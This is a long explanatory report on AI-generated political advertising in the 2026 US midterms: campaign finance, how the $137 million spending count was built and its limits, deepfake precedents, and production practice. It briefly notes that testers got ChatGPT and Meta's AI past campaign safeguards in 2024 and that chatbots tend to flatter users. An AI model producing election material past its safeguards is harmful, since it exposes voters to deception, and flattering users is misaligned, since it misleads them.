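# AI-generated political ads in the 2026 US midterm elections

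## How US campaign ads are paid for, and AI's part in them before 2026

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which political advertisers spent large sums to air ads made with artificial intelligence. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 ads made at least partly with AI, which sponsors had spent more than $137 million to air. The group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Midterms are held halfway through a president's term and fill every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in 2026, according to the Associated Press story in MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*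 (2026).

AI-generated ads were still a small part of political ad spending. AdImpact, a commercial firm that tracks political ads, estimates that advertisers spent more than $12 billion over the 2025–26 cycle. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that this was 8 percent more than in 2024, a presidential year, and about three times the total for the 2018 midterms. The $137 million is a little over 1 percent of the 2025–26 total.

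### Who buys the ads

Candidates buy ads through their own campaign committees, and party committees buy ads to help the party's candidates. The Republican National Committee works for the party as a whole, while the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court will consider walking back campaign spending limits even further* (2025) describes the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) as the party's Senate campaign arm. Democrats have equivalents of both.

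Any other organisation that buys political ads is an outside group. The best known are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate their ads with a candidate. The Senate Leadership Fund, which backs Senate Republicans, had committed $51 million to advertising in Michigan alone by early September 2026. MAGA Inc., the fund associated with President Donald Trump, held more than $400 million in August and spent $10 million of it on a first round of ads for the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, according to *‘Politics is local’* (Cappelletti, Beaumont and Jalonick, 2026).

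Much of campaign finance law depends on whether a sponsor planned an ad with the candidate. If a party or group makes the ad on its own, the money is an independent expenditure, which the law does not limit. The law did limit what a party could spend in coordination with its candidate, including on television ads, until June 30, 2026. That day the Supreme Court struck down those limits by six votes to three in a case brought by the NRSC, as Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court strikes down campaign finance restrictions* (2026) explains. Republicans made use of the ruling, and their candidates' own and coordinated spending came to $2.26 billion for the cycle, a rise of about 40 percent, according to Greenwood.

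The table below totals figures for House, Senate and governor's races from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026). The figures cover January 2025 to June 14, 2026, just before the ruling, when coordinated buying was still tiny.

| Sponsor (spending in $ millions) | Broadcast TV | Connected TV | Social media and Google | Cable TV | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
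| Candidates | 480 | 296 | 192 | 129 | 30 | 1,126 |
| Outside groups | 467 | 304 | 130 | 141 | 26 | 1,067 |
| Coordinated | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 41 |
| All sponsors | 967 | 613 | 325 | 272 | 57 | 2,234 |

Candidates and outside groups spent nearly the same amount overall, but the balance varied by office. Candidates for governor outspent groups by two to one. In Senate races, groups spent $394 million and candidates spent $210 million. Groups also outspent candidates in House races.

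By the autumn, some Senate candidates were buying very little advertising themselves. Sponsors spent about $100 million on the Ohio Senate race in the two weeks to October 11, and outside groups paid for 82 percent of that, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The Republican candidate's separate spending was about $10,000. Across the country, Republicans relied on groups more than Democrats did. Greenwood attributes 59 percent of the Republican side's $5.51 billion in spending over the cycle to what AdImpact calls issue groups.

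Outside groups pay more for airtime than candidates do in the weeks before an election, when broadcasters must offer candidates, but not groups, their lowest rates. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said Republicans were paying more per ad because of their reliance on groups. He gave the same reason for Democrats coming fairly close to them in the number of broadcast airings over those two weeks, despite spending $196 million to the Republicans' $267 million. But a candidate can benefit from a group's harsh ad without having to approve it on screen. Candidates for federal office must appear or speak in their own television ads to approve the message, while a super PAC has to identify only itself.

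### Where the ads run, and what counts as paying

Broadcast television, meaning the local stations that carry networks such as ABC or NBC, takes the largest share of the money. Connected TV (CTV), which is television delivered over the internet, has passed cable, which used to come second. The Wesleyan Media Project's definition of CTV includes ads on devices plugged into a television, such as an Apple TV or a PlayStation, streaming through a cable or satellite company's box, and smart TV apps such as YouTube and Hulu. Using AdImpact's data, Katz (2026) found in *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* that broadcast and cable together took about 61 percent of political ad spending up to October 28, 2026, compared with nearly 72 percent over the whole 2022 cycle. Social media is the smaller digital outlet, where a sponsor pays a company such as Meta or X to show the ad to chosen users.

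A campaign can also post a video on its own account and pay nothing to distribute it. Paid and unpaid videos appear in the same feed, so viewers may not notice the difference, but the law treats them differently. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, classifies a message placed on someone else's website for a fee as a "public communication". The payment may then count as a campaign contribution or expenditure, and the rules on "paid for by" notices apply. Unpaid internet messages are not public communications, and the FEC has exempted most of them since it wrote its internet rules in the 2000s.

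That left a middle case, in which someone publishes a post for free and then pays to promote it. Since March 2024, the definition has also covered messages "promoted for a fee" on a website, device, app or advertising platform, according to *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries*, a note from the law firm Wiley. These rules don't address how a sponsor made the video, and federal law did not require an ad to disclose its use of AI.

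The $137 million is an estimate of what sponsors paid to air ads. It excludes fabricated videos that candidates post for free, even if millions of people watch them and the press covers them widely. It also excludes the cost of making the ads, which can be trivial.

### Generative AI and deepfakes

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, voices or text from instructions or examples. A user can describe a scene or supply a photograph to get a picture or clip, or supply a voice recording to get a new sentence in that voice. Campaigns have many routine uses for it. Rogelberg mentions handshake shots that would otherwise come from a stock footage library.

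The term "deepfake" is narrower and means AI-made video or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) defines the word similarly, but its search for AI-generated ads covers both deepfakes and other AI visuals, so an ad can be among the 220 without impersonating anyone. Footage can also deceive without AI. Fact-checkers use "cheap fake" for real footage that someone has misleadingly cut, slowed or relabelled with ordinary editing tools, and cheap fakes existed long before AI-generated ads.

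### From the first party ad to "not the AI election"

The Republican National Committee released the best-known early AI-generated campaign ad on April 25, 2023, the day President Joe Biden announced his run for re-election. The half-minute video, "Beat Biden", depicted a second Biden term in AI-made pictures styled as news, including an attack on Taiwan, shuttered banks, and crowds at the southern border. The committee stated in small print on the screen that the imagery came from AI. Because the events were set in the future, viewers were unlikely to mistake the pictures for a record of real events.

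In January 2024, people in New Hampshire received a robocall (a recorded, automated call) in which a synthetic voice resembling Biden's told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. This was a deepfake intended to fool voters, though not an ad in the usual sense. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that a New Orleans street magician made the audio and said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. By the end of the year, the political consultant who had hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant in June 2025.

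Many experts took the robocall as a sign of what to expect in the autumn. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of which required a notice on synthetic media close to a vote. Meta told political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI banned the use of its tools for campaigning and blocked images of real people. The expected wave of AI deception did not come. Paul Barrett of New York University concluded that "this was not 'the AI election'" and that misleading voters had turned out not to require generative AI.

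Tuquero collected several explanations for AI's limited role in the campaign. One is that older methods worked well enough. Trump could spread a false claim about noncitizens voting by repeating it in speeches, and a Russian network that wanted to smear Kamala Harris with an invented hit-and-run hired an actor. A study of memes in the campaign, co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College, found that AI-generated images spread less well than traditional ones. The AI content that did catch on mostly illustrated stories already in circulation. After Trump and JD Vance falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio were eating pets, for example, people posted large numbers of AI pictures on the theme.

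Others credited the safeguards. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University thought that detection, public warnings and bans had all mattered. There is some support for this view, as Meta and OpenAI both reported that their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. But the safeguards were incomplete, and anyone determined to make a fake in 2024 could probably have done so. The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages aimed at specific groups of voters, and PolitiFact easily got pictures from Meta's AI that would have suited the pet-eating story.

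Political deepfakes also appeared in 2024. Schiff and two colleagues built a database of them and found that the largest share were satire, followed by those meant to damage someone's reputation and then those made for entertainment. Schiff thought that deepfakes had been fairly effective at stirring up partisan hostility and fixing a misleading picture of a candidate. They mostly exaggerated familiar attacks, such as portraying Harris as a communist or Trump as a fascist. The outcome people had feared, a late deepfake that plausibly swung the result, did not happen.

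### The precedents of 2025

Campaigns may also have held back in 2024 because they expected a penalty. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, reached this view in its research on generative AI in elections. Tim Harper, a co-author of the research, says in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that staff and consultants believed voters would turn against a candidate who made deepfakes. If Harper is right, the restraint depended on that belief, and in 2025 several prominent politicians stopped acting on it.

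In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, state senator Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined every request for a debate. Reid's campaign was open about using AI, but it controlled both sides of the argument. In New York City's mayoral race, former governor Andrew Cuomo posted and soon deleted a deepfake ad that, according to Route Fifty, targeted Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes. Hashmi and Mamdani both won, but their wins are weak evidence that voters punished the fakes, since a single online video is a small part of a long campaign.

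The NRSC, a national party committee, went further in October 2025, during a federal government shutdown. It posted, under its own name, a realistic deepfake video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeating the line "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this about the shutdown to the news outlet Punchbowl News, which published it, but the committee invented the footage of him saying it to a camera. The video is harder to judge than a wholly fabricated speech because the NRSC could defend the quotation as accurate, even though it had made up the delivery and expression that viewers saw.

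Cuomo's ad and the NRSC's video both went out as posts, without a large purchase of airtime, so they would have added almost nothing to a count of ad spending.

Harper also pointed to the White House, where Trump and staff had been posting AI-generated videos that denigrated protesters and political opponents. Some people condemned the videos and others did not, and that kind of split tends to weaken a norm. Harper saw this weakening in both parties and expected it to continue into 2026, partly because the laws then in force in 26 states mostly dealt with disclosure, and partly because social media and AI companies had little political incentive to intervene.

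According to a November 2025 study cited by PolitiFact, campaigns and other political actors were still wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public.

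## What counts as an AI-generated ad and how $137 million was counted

Campaigns may still have been wary of generative AI in late 2025, but many no longer were by the following spring. On May 28, 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project (2026) published its first count of ads "known to be generated or enhanced through the use of AI tools". It had found 33 since the start of the election cycle, 20 of which had first aired since the beginning of April.

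The word "enhanced" covers ads that consist mostly of ordinary footage, and the group sets no minimum amount of AI. A fabricated speech that lasts the whole ad and a normal campaign ad with one synthetic background each count as one AI-generated ad. Sponsors don't have to support a party, so the list also includes ads for independent candidates and ads from groups that campaign on an issue.

### How an ad gets onto the list

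The easiest ads to find are those with an AI disclaimer. The Wesleyan team searches for these disclaimers and accepts them as proof of AI use, which seems safe, since a sponsor has little to gain by falsely claiming to have used AI. The disclaimers can still be easy for viewers to miss. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which the disclaimer appears at the bottom of the screen 20 seconds in.

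To find ads that use AI but have no disclaimer, the team follows news coverage of AI in political ads and adds the ads that reporters identify. It also adds ads that AdImpact has reported as containing AI. AdImpact is well placed to notice them because it keeps a catalogue of more than 1.8 million individual commercial and political ads.

The team finds other ads itself. Student research assistants help the Wesleyan Media Project code political ads, which means watching each one and recording what it contains. Coding staff flag any ad they think is likely to include AI, and the team adds it to the list after confirming the flag. The group's accounts of its method in May and September mention no detection software or other technical test, so confirmation seems to depend on people looking at the ad again.

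In May, the Wesleyan Media Project had "just started" coding ads and had not caught up with those on the air. It was mainly watching for deepfakes. By early September it was also looking for other AI visuals, according to its report *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026).

About half of the 33 ads on the list in May had a disclaimer, so someone had to spot the other 17 or so. By October 11 only 27 percent had one, and reporters, AdImpact or the coders had recognised the remaining 160 or so without a disclaimer from the sponsor.

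For every ad on the list, the team then takes AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to air it. AdImpact (2026) monitors more than a billion television ad airings a day across all 210 US media markets and uses its own method to estimate airtime costs. The Wesleyan total is the sum of these estimates, so any error in them affects the total.

The AI totals cover broadcast television, CTV and digital ads. AdImpact's digital figures include Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X.

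### The totals so far

By early September the list had grown to 164 ads. On October 11 it had 220 ads, which had run in 34 states, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The latest spending figure, $187 million, appeared nine days after the vote in a brief item, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

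| Count | AI-generated ads | Spending to air them | Average per ad | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | $0.60 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Published September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | $0.49 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| Up to October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | $0.62 million | Greenwood; Rogelberg |
| Published November 12 | not given | $187 million | unknown | Deck |

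The team added about nine ads a week over the summer and between ten and eleven a week from early September to October 11. This fits the statement by Travis Ridout, the project's co-director, to Dale Leal that new ads were going into the database "virtually every day".

Spending rose much faster, by a little over $4 million a week during the summer and by nearly $11 million a week in the five weeks to October 11. Campaigns buy much of their airtime in the autumn, and ads already on the list kept running, so the total would have risen even if the team had found no new ads. Ridout's rough estimate for early October was more than 200 ads and over $100 million. The number of ads was close, but the dollar figure looks low.

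The $187 million total warrants more caution than the earlier ones. Deck credits it to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, a journalism institute, but gives neither the number of ads nor the date the count stopped. It is probably an update of the Wesleyan count. Deck writes that the total is more than 3,000 times what sponsors spent in 2024, which is correct if the 2024 figure is Wesleyan's, just under $50,000. If the new total runs to election day, sponsors spent another $50 million or so in the last three weeks, or some $15 million a week, which is plausible given how spending rose through the autumn.

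Deck's item looks wrong, though, in saying that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. On October 11 the Republican share of the ads was 81 percent, and about 42 ads came from everyone else. For those 42 to be only a tenth of the list, the list would have had to grow to about 420 ads in three weeks, with Republicans behind every new one. The 90 percent is more likely a share of the spending, since Republicans already accounted for 88 percent of that in October. The October count is therefore the better figure for anything that depends on the number of ads.

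### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a campaign films its candidate in a real factory and uses AI for a single shot of two people shaking hands. The ad counts as AI-generated because it contains an AI-made picture, but it may not end up on the list. If the handshake looks real, a coder has no reason to look twice, and reporters are unlikely to write about it. Unless the sponsor adds a disclaimer, the team will probably never know the ad used AI.

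A cloned voice is even harder to detect. It should be counted as AI-generated sound, whether it imitates an opponent or reads a new line in the voice of the sponsor's own candidate. But it leaves no visible sign, and the Wesleyan team mentions visuals and video when describing what it looks for. The team's description of the AI totals also leaves out radio, where ads have only sound.

In the Paxton ad, an AI-generated James Talarico, Paxton's Democratic opponent, sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that the words come from remarks Talarico made. The ad stays on the list even if the quotations are accurate, because the scene is AI-made. It is also a deepfake, because it shows Talarico doing something he never did.

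The count excludes cheap fakes, such as a real speech edited to change its meaning, even though they may mislead viewers far more than the handshake would. The list records how sponsors made their ads, not whether the ads are deceptive.

If a chatbot writes an ad's script and actors perform it on camera, all the pictures and sounds in the ad are real. One could stretch the phrase "enhanced through the use of AI tools" to cover such ads, but nobody could identify them by watching, and there are probably a great many. Greenwood reports that political professionals now use AI to draft and refine scripts, among other tasks. In an American Association of Political Consultants survey that Greenwood cites, 83 percent of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59 percent a year earlier. A count that included scripts might cover most of the ads on the air, and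 readers would learn very little from it about what voters saw.

The total covers only paid placement, so a free post on X adds nothing to it, and an ad's share of the total can be a poor guide to how many people saw it. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, that had drawn millions of views by June. The ad shows Talarico apparently wearing a dress and singing a parody of a song from "The Sound of Music". The Wesleyan total could include only what the group paid to place the ad, regardless of how many views it drew.

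### What the money paid for

The $137 million paid for airtime and online placement, and sponsors would have paid the same rates for ads without AI. Rogelberg's description of AI in political ads as "a nine-figure budget line" is therefore misleading.

The total also includes the full cost of an ad's airtime, however little AI the ad contains. If a super PAC spends $2 million to air a conventional ad with two seconds of AI-generated crowd footage, and a House candidate spends $20,000 to air an ad made entirely with AI, the super PAC's ad adds a hundred times as much to the total. A few large purchases of mostly conventional ads could therefore raise the figure substantially, and the published totals don't separate ads made entirely with AI from those that contain only a little.

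The dollar total is also a poor guide to how often the ads appeared. Outside groups pay higher rates than candidates do late in a campaign, so a million dollars from a super PAC buys fewer airings than a million from a candidate. The number of airings would measure exposure better. The Wesleyan Media Project publishes that number for broadcast ads in Senate races as a whole, but its announcements about AI-generated ads have led with spending.

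### A small part of a record total

Political advertisers spent $12.06 billion over the whole cycle, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). The $137 million is 1.1 percent of that. It is 1.2 percent of AdImpact's $11.6 billion projection, which was the only full-cycle figure available in October.

Both percentages slightly understate AI-generated ads' share of spending, because they compare spending on those ads up to October 11 with total spending up to the election. The $187 million figure is a better match for the final total, and is nearly 1.6 percent of it. AdImpact's projection was about $460 million too low, an error more than twice the identified spending on AI-generated ads.

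The AI-generated ads' share of spending is larger without the smaller races. AdImpact's total includes about $3 billion for what it calls downballot races, while the Wesleyan Media Project's regular spending reports cover the House, the Senate and governors. Greenwood's final figures for those three add up to about $8.4 billion. If nearly all of the AI-generated ads ran in those races, they accounted for about 2.2 percent of the spending.

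The same calculation gives about 1 percent for late May, when sponsors had spent just under $2 billion on those races, including $19.7 million on AI-generated ads. Between then and the election, spending on AI-generated ads grew more than ninefold, while all spending on the races grew about fourfold. A good part of the rise from $19.7 million to $187 million is therefore the usual growth in political advertising between May and November. The AI share roughly doubled, but some of that increase must come from the team's better search.

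### What the count misses

The Wesleyan Media Project has called its total an undercount from the start, and its reasons are convincing. Federal law and many states don't require an AI disclaimer, and AI can be used in an ad in ways that leave no trace. Michael Franz, another co-director, cited a deepfake from the race for governor of Maine as an example of what the team catches. It shows a Republican candidate clutching a heap of money and getting a friendly pat from Barack Obama. Franz said the team misses subtler uses of AI.

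The undercount is therefore uneven. The list is almost certain to include an ad showing Obama with a pile of cash and to miss one with an AI-made sunset, so strange and outrageous ads are probably overrepresented. This will get worse as AI tools improve, because coders often have only visual oddities to go on, and better tools produce fewer of them.

Relying on news coverage also biases the list. Reporters write about close Senate races and ads that shock people, so an AI-generated ad in a quiet House race is less likely to be covered. The coders partly correct for this by watching ads whether or not anyone has written about them. Still, any percentage calculated from the list, including each party's share, describes only the ads the team found, and the ones it missed may be different.

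Coding began only in the spring of 2026, so the team had a backlog of ads from 2025 and the winter to work through. Ridout may be right that the 20 ads that had premiered since the beginning of April were a sign of "a rapid increase" in the use of AI, but coders who start in spring will tend to find spring ads. The jump from 33 ads in May to 164 in September reflects both new ads and a much wider search. The rise from 164 to 220 is firmer evidence of growth, because by September the coders were established and already looking for AI visuals of every kind.

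The count may also include a few ads that weren't made with AI. For instance, a coder could mistake conventional computer animation for AI, and the team could agree. I don't expect many of these errors, because the team has to confirm each flag, and they are unlikely to outweigh the AI ads that nobody noticed.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much spending the total misses. If the $187 million were only a third of the true figure, AI-generated ads would have taken just under 5 percent of all political ad spending. So the team could have missed most of these ads, and the great majority of the money would still have gone to ads made without AI pictures or voices. That conclusion would be wrong only if invisible uses such as the handshake were extremely common. They may be, given how many consultants use the tools every week, but there is no direct evidence either way.

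There are few independent checks on the count. *AI-Generated Political Ads Raise Disclosure Concerns Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (Political Bytes, 2026) reported in March that at least 15 campaign ads with AI-generated content had run since November. Wesleyan's figures imply that 13 of the 33 ads in its first count had premiered before April. The two numbers are close, but this is weak support because Political Bytes is a website that calls itself an "AI-powered newsroom", and both tallies could easily rest on the same news stories.

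### The comparison with 2024

The October count was news because the total had grown so much since the previous election. The $137 million was at least 2,740 times the 2024 total, which was less than $50,000. The later total of $187 million is at least 3,740 times the 2024 figure. Ridout told Rogelberg that the really striking thing was the starting point of "about zero".

The multiple of 2,740 for October is close to meaningless because the 2024 base is only $50,000, less than a tenth of what sponsors spent on the average AI-generated ad in 2026. If the team had missed one ad of that average size in 2024, the true multiple would be about 200.

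The team may well have overlooked some AI-generated ads from 2024. In May 2026 the group introduced its AI tracking as "a new line of analysis", which suggests that nobody was checking ads for AI as systematically during the 2024 campaign. There were probably also fewer disclaimers to search for, because fewer states required them in 2024 than in October 2026, when Greenwood put the number at 30.

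Even so, spending on these ads clearly rose a great deal. If the team had missed 99 percent of the spending in 2024, the real figure would have been $5 million, and $137 million would still be 27 times as high, even without counting the ads that the team missed in 2026. The increase could be entirely a counting error only if sponsors had aired well over $100 million of AI-generated ads in 2024 without reporters or researchers noticing, even though many of them were looking for such ads that year.

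The 2024 figure leaves out some of what people remember from that campaign. The New Hampshire robocall, for example, would not have counted because it went out by telephone.

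## How campaigns make ads with generative AI

In October 2025, a 30-second online ad in the South Carolina governor's race imitated a television game show. In "Name That Nancy", two contestants hear a quotation and guess whether it comes from Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress, or Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the House. A super PAC backing another Republican, Alan Wilson, paid for the ad. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies used AI to generate the studio, the audience and the contestants. Trent Wisecup, a partner at FP1, said this took a day, according to Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’*.

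AI replaced the actors, the set and the roughly one week of filming that a conventional version of the ad would have needed. But an ad also needs a script, a voice, editing and a lawyer's approval, and AI has changed some of these stages more than others.

### From script to airing

Consultants traditionally wrote a script themselves and revised it with colleagues and the client. Wisecup could write a script in about five minutes that a client would approve, but he now takes far longer. In *AI Didn’t Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026), he describes giving Google's Gemini 125 of his award-winning ads and rewriting each script until Gemini gives it an A. Because chatbots tend to flatter their users, he has Anthropic's Claude grade the same script. For the most important projects, he also tests the script on two simulated voters, a man and a woman with invented jobs and hometowns, who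 represent the people the candidate needs to win over.

Wisecup says these simulated voters rival the best focus groups he has attended, but he offers no comparison with real voters' reactions, and two chatbots could easily be wrong in the same way about what persuades people. Other ad-makers use AI for first drafts. Melanie McGhee of MeanGreen Media finds such drafts "stilted", according to *From Hard Drives to Hyper-Personalization*, a podcast summary from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC). People still have to choose the message and check that its claims are true.

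The next step is often a storyboard, a sequence of pictures that shows the client each shot before filming. Artists used to draw these pictures, but image generators can now produce realistic ones. People still decide what the ad should show. For an ad about a referendum in North Dakota, McGhee's team represented a Republican lawmaker with a grey suit and a red tie and left out the face to avoid making a deepfake.

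Traditionally, a campaign hired a crew to film the candidate and licensed other shots from a stock library. Video generators can now produce many of those shots from a written description. NOTUS, a Washington news site, noted in October 2025 that Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 had both come out that year. By January 2026, voters in the Texas Senate race were seeing official campaign ads made entirely or mostly of AI-generated material, according to Deseret News (2026). Ads in which real people tell their own stories still have to be filmed, and Wisecup expects those ads to remain central to FP1's work.

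The tools were much harder to use in the previous cycle. Cayce McCabe, a Democratic ad-maker, combined six programs to make a launch video for Peter Dixon, a House candidate in California, and had to process the foreground and background separately. McCabe's team filmed for one day and edited for two, at a cost of about $60,000, according to Campaigns & Elections' *An AI-Driven Launch Ad*.

Ad-makers usually hire a voice actor to narrate the finished ad. They often used to hire one for the rough cut too, but AI has mostly replaced those actors. Rebecca Pearcey of the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette said in mid-2025 that she uses a synthetic voice until she has chosen an actor, and that she sometimes forgets to warn the client, who asks "what is this robot?" (*How Political Pros Are Thinking About AI Right Now*, Campaigns & Elections).

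Editors still cut the ad to exactly 30 seconds, set its pace, and add the music and the "paid for by" notice. They also have to catch mistakes in AI-generated shots, such as malformed hands, but they can replace a bad shot without calling back a crew.

The editor then makes other versions. McGhee says campaigns ask for six-second cuts and vertical formats for phones. AI also makes it practical to vary the content. In Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*, David Naffis suggests an economic message for small-business owners, a healthcare message for older voters, and English and Spanish versions produced together. Naffis runs Adwave, which sells TV advertising to local campaigns, so he has an interest in the idea. He also warns that making more versions of an ad won't fix a muddled message.

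Finally, a lawyer checks the evidence for the ad's claims, the rights to its pictures and music, and the notice saying who sponsored it. Broadcasters may reject a group's ad, but federal law bars them from censoring a candidate's ad. AI has given lawyers more to check, including whether the ad imitates a real person and which of the states where it will run require an AI disclaimer.

### Stock shots, invented scenes and cloned people

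Replacing stock footage is the least controversial use of AI pictures. Stock shots of a generic classroom or factory don't show the candidate's own campaign, so viewers lose little if a computer generates them.

Some ads go further and depict events that didn't happen. If everyone in the scene is fictional, like the contestants in "Name That Nancy", the ad resembles a sketch with actors. An invented scene is a deepfake if it shows real people, as in a 40-second ad from Ken Paxton's primary campaign that showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic Senate candidate.

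A campaign can also use AI to imitate its own candidate, with the candidate's permission. Andrew Cuomo's New York mayoral campaign used AI to show him driving a subway train and cleaning windows. Outside campaigning, the Trump administration let Fannie Mae, a mortgage company under government control, clone the president's voice for an ad. Voters may object even when the candidate consents. In an AAPC Foundation poll that Greenwood reports, 84 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate.

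Campaigns also simulate opponents, who have not consented. In the 2025 Republican primary for governor of New Jersey, Bill Spadea's campaign cloned the voice of his rival Jack Ciattarelli to read an opinion article Ciattarelli had written ten years earlier. Tate Holcombe of GoBig Media, which made the ad, said it carried a very large notice that the voice was AI-generated. The NRSC's Schumer video took the same approach. The consultant Reed Elman calls this a "deep-not-so-fake" because the quotation is real and only the performance is fabricated, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*. The same software can just as easily simulate an opponent saying things they never wrote or said.

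### Costs and turnaround times

Most of the available figures on production times and prices come from people who make or promote AI ads. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), conservative activist Mark Meckler gives one of the fastest times while arguing that AI would help candidates with little money. The lowest exact price is for a non-political commercial that PJ Accetturo of the studio Genre AI made for the 2025 NBA Finals. Wrapbook, which provides film production software, compared the commercial with the other ads shown during the games.

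| Work | With AI | Conventional production | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Name That Nancy", 30 seconds | One day, for the firm's production fee | A weeklong shoot with actors and a set | Wisecup |
| 3D-style animation | One or two days | About a week | Glenn Greenstein, MeanGreen Media |
| Basic television ad | Hours, for hundreds of dollars | Weeks | Naffis |
| "Network quality" commercial | A couple of hours | Not given | Meckler |
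| NBA Finals commercial | Two days, for $2,000 | $400,000 to $500,000 | Accetturo |

The production times are broadly consistent and suggest that AI can cut a week or more of work to a day or two. The prices are less reliable, because Wisecup didn't disclose FP1's fee and the NBA comparison sets one unusually cheap ad against expensive national commercials. The NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, gave a more modest estimate, saying that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work", according to Semafor's *As Republicans embrace AI in campaigning, Democrats bet on a backlash*.

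These times also leave out the scripting and the time that clients and lawyers need to approve the result.

### Why the savings matter more to small campaigns

A statewide campaign spends most of its advertising budget on airtime. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, had spent nearly $29 million on ads before the college football season, according to The Texas Tribune. If AI had saved his campaign $200,000 in production costs, that money would have paid for only about 0.7 percent more advertising.

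A small campaign in a competitive state assembly race may have a total budget of $200,000, according to Naffis, who says such candidates often couldn't justify paying for even two television ads. If the two ads together cost $40,000, they would take a fifth of the budget. If they cost a few hundred dollars each, nearly all of it could go to airtime. Julie Sweet of the AAPC made a similar point to NOTUS about small campaigns that need many digital ads. But a cheap ad can still waste money, and Naffis says small campaigns often spread their airtime too thinly.

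Many races fall between these extremes. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 on airtime for each AI-generated ad on the Wesleyan Media Project's October list, so a $60,000 production like McCabe's would have cost about a tenth as much. Saving that amount is worthwhile, but it doesn't explain why sponsors with millions to spend would choose AI.

Speed is a better explanation for them, especially when they need to answer an attack or use a story while it is still in the news. Campaigns made ads quickly before AI, too. McGhee recalls sending out finished ads every day in 2016, late into the night. An editor could always put new narration over old clips and photographs. AI lets a campaign respond just as quickly with a scene nobody has filmed.

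Some campaigns also want the attention that AI brings, and a day of free coverage can help a candidate more than the money saved on a shoot. In Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI*, an anonymous Republican ad-maker said that AI-generated ads get press coverage whether they are good or bad. Cuomo's spokesperson told NOTUS that the campaign wanted a cartoonish look to stand out from other political commercials.

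### How consultants use AI

AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) found that 83 percent of consultants use AI at least weekly, up from 59 percent in the previous survey. Daily use rose from 34 to 57 percent and was higher among Republicans than Democrats. AAPC surveyed 213 members online between March 7 and 15, 2026. The previous survey had 200 respondents and ran from April 22 to May 4, 2025.

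The margins of error were just under 7 percentage points, so the 24-point rise is too large to be sampling noise. The level of AI use is less certain, because respondents chose whether to take part and people who use AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. Respondents were also unusually senior, and 57 percent owned a firm or were partners in one.

Few of the consultants were using AI mainly to make ads. Asked for the most valuable ways AI had helped their work, 38 percent named drafting proposals, presentations or internal material, and 37 percent named summarising or analysing large amounts of text. About a fifth chose ad scripts, talking points or speeches. Only 16 percent chose creating content such as videos, graphics or ad copy, up from 12 percent in 2025. The 83 percent therefore shows that AI had become an ordinary office tool in political consulting, and is not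 the share of consultants making AI-generated ads.

### Voice actors and crews

Voice actors were affected early because ad-makers first used AI to replace the narration in rough cuts. Scott Lindman, an agent for political voice talent, said in 2025 that work on demos and focus-group recordings was slower than usual, though he acknowledged that it was not an election year. The voice artist Ian Fishman thought less experienced performers were losing work but final narration was safe for now, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent*.

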